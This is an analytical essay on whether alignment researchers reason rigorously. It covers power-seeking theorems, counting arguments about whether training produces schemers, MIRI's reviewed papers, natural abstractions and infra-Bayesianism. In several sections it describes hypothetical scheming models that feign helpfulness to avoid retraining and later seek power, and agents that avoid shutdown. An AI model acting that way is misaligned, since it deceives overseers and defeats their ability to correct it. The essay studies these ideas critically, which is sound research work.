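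$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward the best policy can collect starting from state $s$, with each step's reward weighted $\gamma$ times as much as the previous step's. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a patient agent in the off state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. In the hallway it has power 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

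Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows by example that the more powerful option isn't always the one that most goals favor. One action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of the reward draws. For most goals, the more powerful state is a detour, much as a large airport offers more destinations but is out of the way if your local one has the flight you want. Power is an average over goals, while a claim about "most" goals depends on how many goals favor an option. People had argued about power-seeking in prose for years without having to separate the two.

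### How much of this carries over to trained systems?

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of its world, that the world has finitely many states, and that the agent acts optimally. Their proof also requires the options after one action to contain a relabeled copy of the options after the other. When they say "most", they count every rearrangement of the rewards equally. They admit that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers try to specify good rewards, but they suspect that good rewards may be hard to specify.

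The paper's model contains no humans for the agent to overpower. The paper conjectures that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but says it is not yet formally understood when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. Labeling the claim a conjecture follows Jaffe and Quinn's advice, but a reader who remembered only the title could easily mistake the conjecture for the theorem.

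*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) notes that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal, and extends the result to many other ways of making decisions. In each of these, changing a parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the agent toward different outcomes. The small example suggests why optimality isn't needed. An agent that picked one of the four end states at random would also avoid shutdown 3/4 of the time, because three of the four avoid shutdown.

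This makes the equal votes matter more. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, outcomes that he values at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that would make him a criminal, without making him any likelier to have become one. That likelihood depends on which values an upbringing tends to produce or, for an AI, which values training tends to produce, and the theorem doesn't model training.

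Thorstad also suggests replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the hallway still has three rooms, a patient agent enters Dreamland in 9/12 of the draws. Changing only how the off state is represented therefore reverses the result. Defenders of the argument could accept this, but then designers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then they have given up the assumption that made shutdown look unlikely, which is that each state is equally likely to be the best one.

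The real world has vastly more end states than any Dreamland that engineers could build, and a defender might cite this in reply. But it supports the defender's case only if a trained system's values are distributed over those states roughly at random, which is the point in dispute.

Thorstad's own case for optimism is weaker. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify a decent answer, but a system only pretending to be decent would give the same answer.

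Turner has become one of the more severe critics of how people use his results. A footnote in the revised paper warns that it assumes reward functions describe a trained agent's goals, which is roughly true for some systems, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, and untrue for others. In 2024 he went further, arguing that engineers use reward during training to control how strongly each example changes a network's parameters, and that this does not imply the finished network will try to maximize reward. He now thinks that studying optimal policies is misleading for alignment, and regrets spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems. He still worries about people who deliberately build autonomous agents and give them large projects.

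### Newer results are narrower

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are chosen at random, which Thorstad disputes. Gallow finds that rational choice is then biased toward leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's present desires, and keeping options open. But, as Thorstad reports, Gallow doubts that the bias toward keeping options open would lead an agent to disempower humanity, because a world with fewer people to deal with may offer fewer options. That bias also differs from a bias toward making sure options stay open.

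The result about desires is in dispute too. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. That argument is about what rationality requires, while Gallow's is about which choices random desires tend to favor, so both could be right.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favorable to Bostrom. It defines three versions of the instrumental convergence thesis, of different strengths, and concludes that there is some truth to it. But in many situations, neither of two options gives an agent more power in a sense that matters for every goal. For example, one might bring money and the other political allies. The thesis then doesn't help predict which the agent will choose. It becomes more predictive if an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, since such power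 would include whatever the other options offer. So the thesis may be of little use for predicting the ordinary decisions of today's systems and still be informative about the cases that worried Bostrom.

### More goals, more schemers?

Another argument also relies on counting, but it is about whether training will produce schemers, which are models that behave well in training only so that they can gain power later.

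Suppose a company trains an assistant by rewarding helpful answers. The result could be a model whose goal is to be helpful, or one whose goal is to cover the Sahara with tulips. If the second model understands that the company would retrain it for revealing its goal, it will give the same helpful answers and wait. Almost any other long-term goal in place of the tulips would also produce a schemer. This argument assumes instrumental convergence, because the tulip model has a reason to cooperate only if surviving and gaining power later would help it plant tulips.

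Joe Carlsmith set out this argument in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can earn it with a very wide range of goals. So there are "more" schemers, and, other things equal, we should expect training to select one. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. He prefers a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves significant weight. He admits that this version isn't especially principled.

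### The same count predicts that networks can't learn

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. A network that generalizes must correctly answer questions it has never seen, while one that has only memorized its training data can answer them in any way. There are many more ways to memorize than to generalize, so by the same reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that only memorizes.

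For example, a function that takes ten yes-or-no values and gives a yes-or-no answer has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs. Suppose we train a network on 512 of them and it learns those answers perfectly. Each of the other 512 answers could still be yes or no, so $2^{512}$ functions fit the training data, a number with 155 digits. Exactly one of these functions is right on all the remaining inputs, and only about three in a million are right on even 60%. If training picked one of the functions at random, the network would do about as well on new inputs as a coin flip.

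Belrose and Pope give the example of four-digit addition. The researchers they cite trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The share of functions that fit those problems and also get more than half of the others right was too small for standard mathematical software to compute, but the network still learned to generalize.

Ordinary training avoids the bad functions even though networks can represent them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on held-out examples. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were usually close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

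Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favor any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50% chance. In Dreamland, Thorstad exploits the same weakness by dividing one "off" state into nine.

The parody shows that "there are more functions of this kind" doesn't imply "training will probably find one", but it doesn't show that scheming is improbable. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which requires further arguments that they give only briefly. For example, they say networks favor functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply at a subtle sign that it can escape.

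Good test results are strong evidence against memorization but much weaker evidence against scheming. Researchers discover memorization by testing a network on new examples, and they have spent decades developing methods that reduce it. A competent schemer would pass tests on new examples, because it behaves well whenever it thinks someone is checking.

### Hubinger counts programs instead

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had used counting arguments himself, agreed that counting functions is a mistake and said one should count programs instead. Many programs compute the same function, since you can add comments or lines that do nothing, and a simple function needs less code, which leaves more room for these additions.

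Suppose every program in the ten-input example is 2,000 bits long, including any padding. A simple rule, such as answering yes if most of the inputs are yes, might take 100 bits. The other 1,900 bits can be anything, so $2^{1900}$ programs compute this rule. A program that looks up its answers needs 1,024 bits for the table and perhaps 76 to read it, which leaves 900 free. There are $2^{512}$ tables that fit the training data, each with $2^{900}$ programs, or $2^{1412}$ programs in all. So the simple rule has $2^{488}$ times as many programs as all those tables combined.

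If we count this way, we should expect learning. The count closely matches Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. A commenter in the forum discussion *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* notes that weighting all programs below some maximum length equally gives almost the same result.

Hubinger's correction answers the parody of the counting argument, but the argument about scheming then has to be made again from the start. Suppose a program stores its goal in one place, and that specifying "be helpful" takes 50 bits. A schemer can have almost any goal there, which multiplies the number of schemers by nearly $2^{50}$. But a schemer also needs instructions for deciding when to cooperate and when to stop. If those instructions take 20 bits, schemers still outnumber helpful programs by a factor of $2^{30}$. If they take 80 bits, helpful programs outnumber schemers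 by the same factor. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the second figure is small. An AI powerful enough to worry about can already plan ahead and deceive people, he said, so scheming adds little to the length of the program. He conceded that deception takes extra computation, since a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its false story, and that this counts at least slightly against schemers.

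Belrose and Pope would reject the example itself, because they doubt that networks keep their goals in a separate slot. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from reusable parts. They think a "goal" is mostly our summary of how a system behaves, so it makes no sense to hold the rest of the system fixed and count the goals that could fill the slot.

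Belrose also saw no reason why counting programs should help us understand networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters a little at a time. Hubinger answered that he was using programs to expose a mathematical error, and that one should replace them with whatever comes closest to real networks. He preferred to count parameter settings. He agreed that it is very hard to draw conclusions about deception from facts about parameters, and he did not claim to have an airtight proof.

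Part of the dispute was about what Hubinger had originally meant. In an earlier talk he had compared aligned models to Jesus Christ, who wants what God wants, and to Martin Luther, who follows the Bible. He said there was essentially one Christ but several Luthers. Belrose thought he was counting functions. Hubinger said he had never believed in counting functions, but when someone at the talk asked what he was counting, he had answered that he meant either the network's weights or its function, and that the two were close to one-to-one. The parody works because weights and functions are not close to one-to-one. Hubinger could pass Tao's test, but his exact version didn't count what his audience thought he was counting.

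Before the dispute, people could say "there are more schemers" without saying what they were counting. Afterwards, both sides agreed that the count of functions was worthless. One participant therefore seems too harsh in complaining that formal notation had never, in his experience, helped the case for scheming and had sometimes given it undeserved credibility.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

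Neither side has persuaded the other. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) says that an AI may pursue something other than what its makers trained it for, because an AI can perform well in training in many ways. One LessWrong reviewer thought Belrose and Pope had answered this kind of reasoning and gave their essay a grudging +9. After reading Byrnes's comment, the reviewer cut the score to +1.

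The reviewer still thought that the book's explanation implied failures that don't happen in practice. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the problem went away. Countless strange strategies would also have fit those few games, but the agent learned the one its designers wanted. Another user replied that for the things people want from advanced AI, the unwanted generalizations still far outweigh the wanted ones under any reasonable weighting. He didn't calculate such a weighting, and the coin agent was far too simple to scheme, so neither his reply nor the experiment can settle the question.

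*counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post from May 2026, restates the counting argument in general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. People who disagree about scheming mostly disagree about whether training is such a reason. To find out, someone would have to estimate how much of the parameter space that fits the training data produces schemers. Turner thinks anyone who could do this could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of why networks generalize.

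## Do alignment researchers skip the rigorous stage?

Alignment writers repeated the coherence claim for about sixteen years, although the theorems they cited didn't support it. You would expect mistakes like this if they had skipped the rigorous stage, but this is only one mistake, and trained mathematicians sometimes cite theorems carelessly too.

Hardly anyone has used Tao's stages to ask whether alignment researchers skip the rigorous one. Even *a tale of two rigours* applies the stages only to mathematics degrees. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who hoped to learn enough mathematics for alignment in a year or two, warned that mathematical research needs both intuition and rigor, but didn't mention the stages. So we have to infer an answer from evidence collected for other reasons.

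### Five results and twelve reviewers

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI, so it organized an unusually thorough review of MIRI's work on agent foundations. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months, favoring work by newer staff at the foundation's request. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Four of the foundation's technical advisors also assessed the work, and one of its program officers spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought it mattered.

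Overall, the reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors thought an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce about as much in one to three years. The foundation also doubted that agent foundations would do much to reduce the risks from AI, though it called this conclusion tentative. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered.

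A paper can be unimpressive without lacking rigor, though. In the reviews Open Philanthropy published as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the main complaint is different for each paper.

In the first paper, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar showed how a proof-checking system could reason about a copy of itself. They built their method in HOL, a language for formal proofs, so their work was rigorous. The outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer mainly complained that nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself, the use it was developed for.

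The second paper is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A probability of about 1/10 seems reasonable for the claim that the $10^{100}$th digit of π is 7. But the digit is already determined, so a reasoner who obeys the usual rules of probability and sees every logical consequence has to assign 0 or 1. The paper defines a weaker standard, inductive coherence, and gives an algorithm that meets it.

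One reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason to care about these particular properties. The algorithm is extremely slow, and someone who stops it early probably can't know how far its current answer is from its final one. An advisor added that a program could meet the standard while claiming to be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it corrected itself after enough computation. These complaints are about whether the definition is adequate, so more careful proofs wouldn't answer them.

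Only the third paper had serious problems in its proofs. It concerns a forecaster who learns the outcomes of her predictions after delays that can grow without limit. One step relied on an inequality that caps the probability that a random total reaches a threshold $M$. The cap holds if you fix $M$ in advance, but the proof used a threshold that depended on the data. If you roll ten dice, for example, the chance that they add up to at least 50 is under 1%. But if you wait until after the roll and set the threshold equal to the total, the dice always reach it.

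The reviewer who found this suspected that the authors could fix the proof with considerable effort. A second reviewer complained of hand-waving, but thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied for MIRI and conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the paper, had posted clarifications on two other points in the same review. Soares did not mention the threshold, for which the reviewer had already suggested a fix. Before the reviews came in, he had given a 92% chance that an outside reviewer would rate this paper "meh" or "bad", but had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

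This is a fairly mild case by Tao's test, because when someone asked for details, the authors could supply at least some of them. Soares also admitted that they weren't natives of the subfield, online learning, and that their notation was more unusual than it needed to be. They may have been well trained in logic but still beginners at the kind of probability this proof required.

The overall rating also depended heavily on which result people looked at. No outside reviewer assessed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI hadn't yet written it up. A year later, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), an outstanding machine learning researcher reviewed it very positively. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, although most of its advisors' arguments still left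 the foundation skeptical.

### Wentworth's theorem and what he built on it

The best evidence that theorists skip steps comes from John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has compact summaries, useful for prediction, on which many different minds will converge. *Abstractions are not Natural* summarizes and disputes this hypothesis. If Wentworth is right, an AI will probably have a concept of a tree much like ours. It might even have our concept of what people want, and engineers could then look for that concept inside the AI and use it.

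Wentworth's Telephone Theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_n$ the version that the $n$th player hears. Each player hears only the previous one, so information about $M_0$ can be lost along the way but never regained. The theorem describes what is left after many steps. Roughly, there are functions $f_n$ such that

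$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(M_0 \mid M_n) = P(M_0 \mid f_n(M_n)),$$

with both equations becoming exact as $n$ grows. In other words, the only information that survives a long chain is information that every later player passes on perfectly.

For example, if you measure the molecules of a gas in a sealed box with even a slight error, collisions soon make your knowledge of their positions useless. But the number of molecules and their total energy don't change, so you can still use them to predict the gas's behavior much later. Anyone else who studied the gas would end up using the same few quantities.

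The theorem holds even when what survives over long distances isn't a short summary. If the players pass along a billion-digit number without any mistakes, for example, the function $f_n$ has to keep all billion digits. The theorem also isn't about minds, so it can't by itself show that people and neural networks learn the quantities that survive.

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Jenner, Lang and Chan separated Wentworth's main claims from his theorems and found that several of the claims had no theoretical support. They also had to supply formal proofs of some of his results themselves. Chan proved the Telephone Theorem, and Lang proved a result about when a large body of data has a small summary. They worried that Wentworth hadn't run any major empirical tests almost two years after announcing the project.

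Wentworth basically agreed that the support was missing. He said he had got overexcited and made one claim too strongly. He had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that whatever passes down the chain unchanged would in practice be low-dimensional, and he now thought this was arguably false in general. Soares, who studied the work separately, praised Wentworth's intuitions but thought he had oversold the technical ideas.

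This is close to what Jaffe and Quinn warned about, although the outcome was better than they would have predicted. Other people did the detailed work, got credit on the forums, and won a concession from the author. But readers had been relying on these ideas for years before anyone wrote out the proofs.

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell is more exact and makes more limited claims. Suppose you have two photographs of the same street sign, each with its own smudges, and you can read the street's name from either one. Once you know the name, you can't learn anything more about one photograph from the other. The name is an example of what Wentworth and Lorell call a *natural latent*, a hidden variable with these two properties.

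Suppose someone else explains the photographs with a different hidden variable, $M$. We assume only that $M$ accounts for everything the photographs have in common, meaning that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $M$. The street's name can be computed from either photograph, so it equals both $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$. Given $M$, these two quantities are independent but always equal, which is possible only if they are constant. So $M$ must determine the street's name, whatever other information it contains.

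Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which the conditions hold only approximately, since real photographs are sometimes illegible. The result is a theorem about when two minds must share a concept. It doesn't establish how often the conditions hold for things that matter in alignment, such as human values, but a critic can now ask which of the two conditions fails.

### Infra-Bayesianism has proofs but few readers

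Another of the five results that MIRI submitted in 2016 was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, which got very mixed reviews. In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a much larger theory, infra-Bayesianism, on the Alignment Forum. They published full proofs in separate posts, so they did not skip the rigorous stage.

The theory starts from the problem that, in Solomonoff induction, the truth about the world may be missing from the reasoner's list of hypotheses. For example, a sequence of bits might have a 0 in every even position and a pattern in the odd positions that is too complicated for any hypothesis on the list. Because every hypothesis is wrong about the odd bits, the reasoner may never settle on one that gets the even bits right.

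Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis be a whole set of probability distributions instead of just one. One such set contains every distribution in which the even bits are 0, whatever the odd bits do. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in C}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U],$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, $C$ is the set of distributions and $U$ is the agent's utility. Suppose the agent can guess each bit and win or lose a dollar, or pass. It guesses 0 at every even position, because it wins a dollar even in the worst case. At odd positions it has no reason to guess.

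The hard part is learning from evidence. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. You draw one ball. If it's yellow, you win $90. If it isn't, someone tells you so, and you win $90 if you correctly guess whether it's red or black. Each winning ball adds a dollar to your expected winnings. If you plan to guess black, all 60 black and yellow balls win, so you expect $60 whatever the mixture. If you plan to guess red, the 30 red balls win along with any yellow ones, so in the worst case you expect only $30. You should therefore plan to guess black.

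You then learn that the ball isn't yellow. If you simply update each possible mixture, red has at worst a 1/3 chance of winning, when there are 60 black balls, while black could have no chance, when there are none. So you switch to red and abandon your plan, even though you knew from the start that you might learn this. The mistake was to forget that a mixture with no black balls, which is bad for your guess now, had 60 yellow balls that would have won you the prize. Kosoy and Appel's update rule keeps track of what the agent would have won in the cases it has ruled out, and they prove that an agent using it sticks to its original plan.

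Kosoy wants proofs because we can't predict the behavior of much more capable systems from experiments on today's systems alone. She thinks a theory has to connect the two, and that people need good reasons to trust it before the more capable systems exist.

Exact definitions have also made the theory's defects easier to see. In an extension for agents that are part of the physical world, an agent can't prefer that a computation not take place, so if suffering is a kind of computation, the agent can't treat it as simply bad. Kosoy pointed this out herself, but people might have missed it for years if the theory had been informal.

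The proofs still don't establish that choosing by the worst case is a good model of rational choice. If the set contains every possible distribution, nearly all policies have equally bad worst cases, so the rule's usefulness depends heavily on which sets the agent considers.

Few alignment researchers seem to have worked through the theory, which requires a good deal of measure theory and functional analysis. Its rigor can't do much for the field if hardly anyone reads the results. Other people have written simplified introductions, but the situation is still similar to Thurston's work on foliations, where complete proofs didn't help most people enter the subject.

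Other mathematical programmes are also small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of technical safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full time. The outputs it lists include the paper on natural latents and one by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on factored space models. The second paper studies when two variables are independent because of how they arise and not by coincidence.

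For example, suppose you flip two coins and record whether they match. If the second coin is fair, you learn nothing about the first from the record. But this is a coincidence, because if the second coin landed heads 90% of the time, a match would suggest that the first landed heads too. Garrabrant and colleagues define a kind of independence that excludes such coincidences, and prove that two variables have it exactly when they stay independent however you bias the underlying coins.

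Probably only a small share of all alignment researchers prove theorems, though the catalogue's estimate doesn't measure that share. One forum commenter, who reported meeting between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years, thought the vast majority were doing tractable work whose results are easy to show.

### Easy problems

Wentworth thinks this choice of problems is the field's main fault. In a harsh post from December 2024, he compared most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see.

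He imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people would use to check it. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and switches topics. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Wentworth doesn't think Bob's results help with the real problem, but people can see that Bob is producing something much more easily than they can measure whether it helps.

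Neither of them has a problem with rigor. Bob's results could be correct. Theorems are also visible results, so the same pressure could lead a mathematician to prove whatever happens to be provable. The advisor who criticized inductive coherence had a similar worry and expected studying a real system would easily give stronger results.

Several of Wentworth's readers weren't convinced. One thought he was far too confident about both his examples, and that people often abandon an approach at the first apparent obstacle. Another pointed out that many academics paid little attention to GPT-2, and that when it appeared nobody could tell whether a program that wrote amusing stories was a first step toward general intelligence. A third noted that theorists disagree about which problems are hard, so someone who refuses to work on easier ones may spend years on the wrong problem.

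Wentworth blames recruitment, especially through student clubs. He thinks newcomers need roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because people who know a lot of applied mathematics can borrow tools from other subjects. Someone from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants had been undergraduates. Another commenter asked whether anyone had checked that physics postdocs make progress on these problems. Wentworth's evidence is mostly his impression of the people at one conference.

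### What a mathematics degree leaves out

*a tale of two rigours* suggests that even a good mathematical education would solve only half the problem, though its author values that half. Some fellow students dropped out after their first exams because they couldn't argue for facts that seemed obvious, or even say what was missing from their arguments. Those who stay learn to distrust their own beliefs, which is useful outside mathematics.

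But undergraduates practice it on material chosen by other people. Their courses sometimes specify exactly what an exam can cover, and they rarely meet an open question. They become good at criticizing ideas but get little practice at coming up with good ones. The author therefore thinks mathematics departments teach skepticism throughout the degree but have no organized way to teach research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. On this view, Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* and Donald Knuth's *Surreal Numbers* are attempts to teach taste through a story.

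If this is right, a rigorous education might have kept people from making the coherence mistake, but it wouldn't have helped them judge whether coherence was worth studying. That judgment is a matter of taste, which is also what Wentworth criticizes in Bob.

### Can people formalize too early?

Some alignment researchers think that demanding exact definitions now would make things worse. When Jenner and colleagues criticized Wentworth's lack of precision, he replied partly that people who don't yet know the right formal version of an idea should sketch it at the level of detail they think they know. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has done research at MIRI, warns newcomers that minds are large and strange, and that people who discuss only neat mathematical or empirical questions will also end up working on what is easy to study rather than what matters.

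Yudkowsky made a related argument before the 2016 reviews, in an email that Soares published. He thought progress in AI safety was mostly progress in conceptual clarity. His example begins with the joke that you might want an AI to have an off switch but not want to be the person holding it. Stuart Armstrong turned this worry into the problem of designing an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch. Armstrong's first solution failed completely, but Yudkowsky counted it as a large advance because people could now see that there was an open problem. He expected the techniques people eventually use to have simple cores, and when a MIRI result looked hard, he took that as a sign that the researchers were still confused.

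The history of engineering offers some support for leaving rigorous theory until later. When a colleague compared machine learning to alchemy in 2017, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics.

But this comparison holds only if the early versions are safe to build. Engineers could learn from a steam engine that exploded, whereas many alignment researchers fear a failure that nobody would survive.

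The 2016 papers are also a good example of early formalization that worked. Soares says that neither the paper on inductive coherence nor the one on delayed outcomes was particularly compelling on its own. The first described how to respect logical relations between statements, and the second how to learn from patterns. Any good reasoner should do both. Once MIRI's researchers had an algorithm for each, they found that the simple methods for one didn't fit with the simple methods for the other, a conflict that isn't apparent when the two goals are described in prose. Their attempts to combine the two led to logical induction.

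A definition can be worth writing down even if its authors expect to replace it. It does harm when people stop revising it or cite theorems about it as if they were about the informal idea. Armstrong's failed solution also supports formalizing early, since he had to state it clearly enough for others to see why it failed.

### Theorists, experimenters and newcomers

Most of the theorists described here can state and prove their claims, and several have done so at great length. They have other weaknesses. Wentworth claimed more than his theorems showed, and the MIRI authors were working in a subfield they didn't know well. A researcher whom MIRI once supported says it engaged too little with earlier research, and blames hubris. Reviewers also thought the paper on delayed outcomes engaged too little with earlier research. One of them listed nine works on learning from delayed feedback, including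 several the authors had missed, and thought they could have used the existing framework instead of inventing their own.

Researchers who run experiments on AI models don't need proofs for most of their work, so it makes little sense to ask whether they skipped a stage of mathematical training. For them, rigor means things like controlled comparisons and honest reporting of failures. A forum commenter recalled that cognitive neuroscientists wasted much effort repeating studies that others had tried without success and never reported. Alignment has fewer journals to reject such results, but the commenter suspects that people still report failures less often than successes.

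These researchers come closer to Tao's first stage when they predict how future systems will behave, even if they base their predictions on careful experiments. Another commenter wrote that Anthropic's researchers can show that a phenomenon exists in current models, but that nobody there has a scientific theory strong enough to justify great confidence that a safety technique will keep working on later models.

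Newcomers are the most likely to miss the rigorous stage entirely, because they can publish on a forum from their first day and the field has no standard course on its hardest questions. Benson-Tilsen recommends that they practice by taking five complete plans for building a safe AI, finding the fundamental reason each one fails, then inventing one or two of their own and breaking those too. He thinks they should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. Lakatos's imaginary pupils get much the same training, but in alignment no teacher can confirm that a plan is really broken.

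He also suggests paying newcomers to investigate the problem from scratch for one to four years, although he admits this is expensive. Many newcomers now depend on much shorter funding. One junior researcher described trying to produce papers for longer than was sensible, partly because short grants made it important to show progress. The researcher advised people with stable funding to spend more of their early time learning.

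## Can heuristic reasoning itself be given exact rules?

A newcomer to alignment mostly has to judge unproved claims, but mathematicians also believe many things without proof. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, but mathematicians are confident that there are and can explain why. They distrust other unproved claims that look just as reasonable. If someone could write down the rules behind these judgments, people might be able to apply them to claims about AI that nobody expects to prove.

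Two groups of alignment researchers have tried to write down exact rules for heuristic reasoning. One was at MIRI and the other is at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mostly on theory.

### Twin primes up to a million

A number near $x$ has a chance of about $1/\ln x$ of being prime, which near a million is about one in 14. Suppose we treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent. Then the chance that both are prime is about $1/(\ln x)^2$, and adding up these chances gives an estimate for the number of pairs up to $N$:

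$$\int_2^N \frac{dx}{(\ln x)^2}.$$

For a million this comes to about 6,250. (A cruder version, $N/(\ln N)^2$, uses the chance at the top of the range for every number and gives about 5,240.) The true count is 8,169, according to the table in Maynard's *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* (2019), so the estimate is almost a quarter too low.

The calculation ignored shared divisibility. If $x$ is a prime above 2, then $x+2$ is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The number 3 works the other way. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, but $x$ and $x+2$ both avoid it only if $x$ leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3. So we multiply by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes are closer to 1. Multiplying them all together gives

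$$2\prod_{p>2}\frac{1-2/p}{(1-1/p)^2}\approx 1.3203.$$

The corrected estimate is 8,248, which is only 79 too high. Up to $10^{15}$ the error is less than one part in a million.

The same method can fail completely. For primes that differ by 1, assuming independence again predicts about 6,250 pairs up to a million, but 2 and 3 are the only pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

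*An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (Caldwell, 2021) describes a subtler failure. In 1972 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that two conjectures about primes by G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood contradict each other. The first, which extends the twin-prime reasoning to longer patterns, is that the numbers in a pattern are all prime infinitely often unless some prime always divides one of them. The second is that, far enough along the number line, no stretch of $k$ consecutive numbers contains more primes than the first $k$ numbers do. The second seems obvious because primes thin out, and by 1974 people had checked it for $k$ up to 500. Tony Forbes later found an explicit pattern of 4,954 numbers, spanning 48,098, that should be all prime infinitely often if the first conjecture is true. That would violate the second conjecture, because there are fewer than 4,954 primes below 48,098.

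Most mathematicians think the conjecture about stretches is the false one. Hardy and Littlewood based it largely on the primes below 200, but they could derive the conjecture about patterns from a calculation that makes accurate predictions.

The counting argument for scheming resembles the uncorrected estimate of 6,250, though this comparison is an inference. Number theorists can calculate the correction to their estimate and check the result against a table, but nobody can yet calculate or check a correction for the effect of training.

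### A stock market for theorems

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a puzzle about confidence. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, but how much more confident should they have become? Ordinary probability theory can't provide an answer, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs.

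They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every statement, which is also her probability for it, and she has to buy and sell at that price. Meanwhile a slow process publishes theorems. By day $n$, for example, it might have published every statement with a proof of at most $n$ characters. A trader is a rule that places orders based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its calculation for day $n$ takes no longer than some fixed power of $n$.

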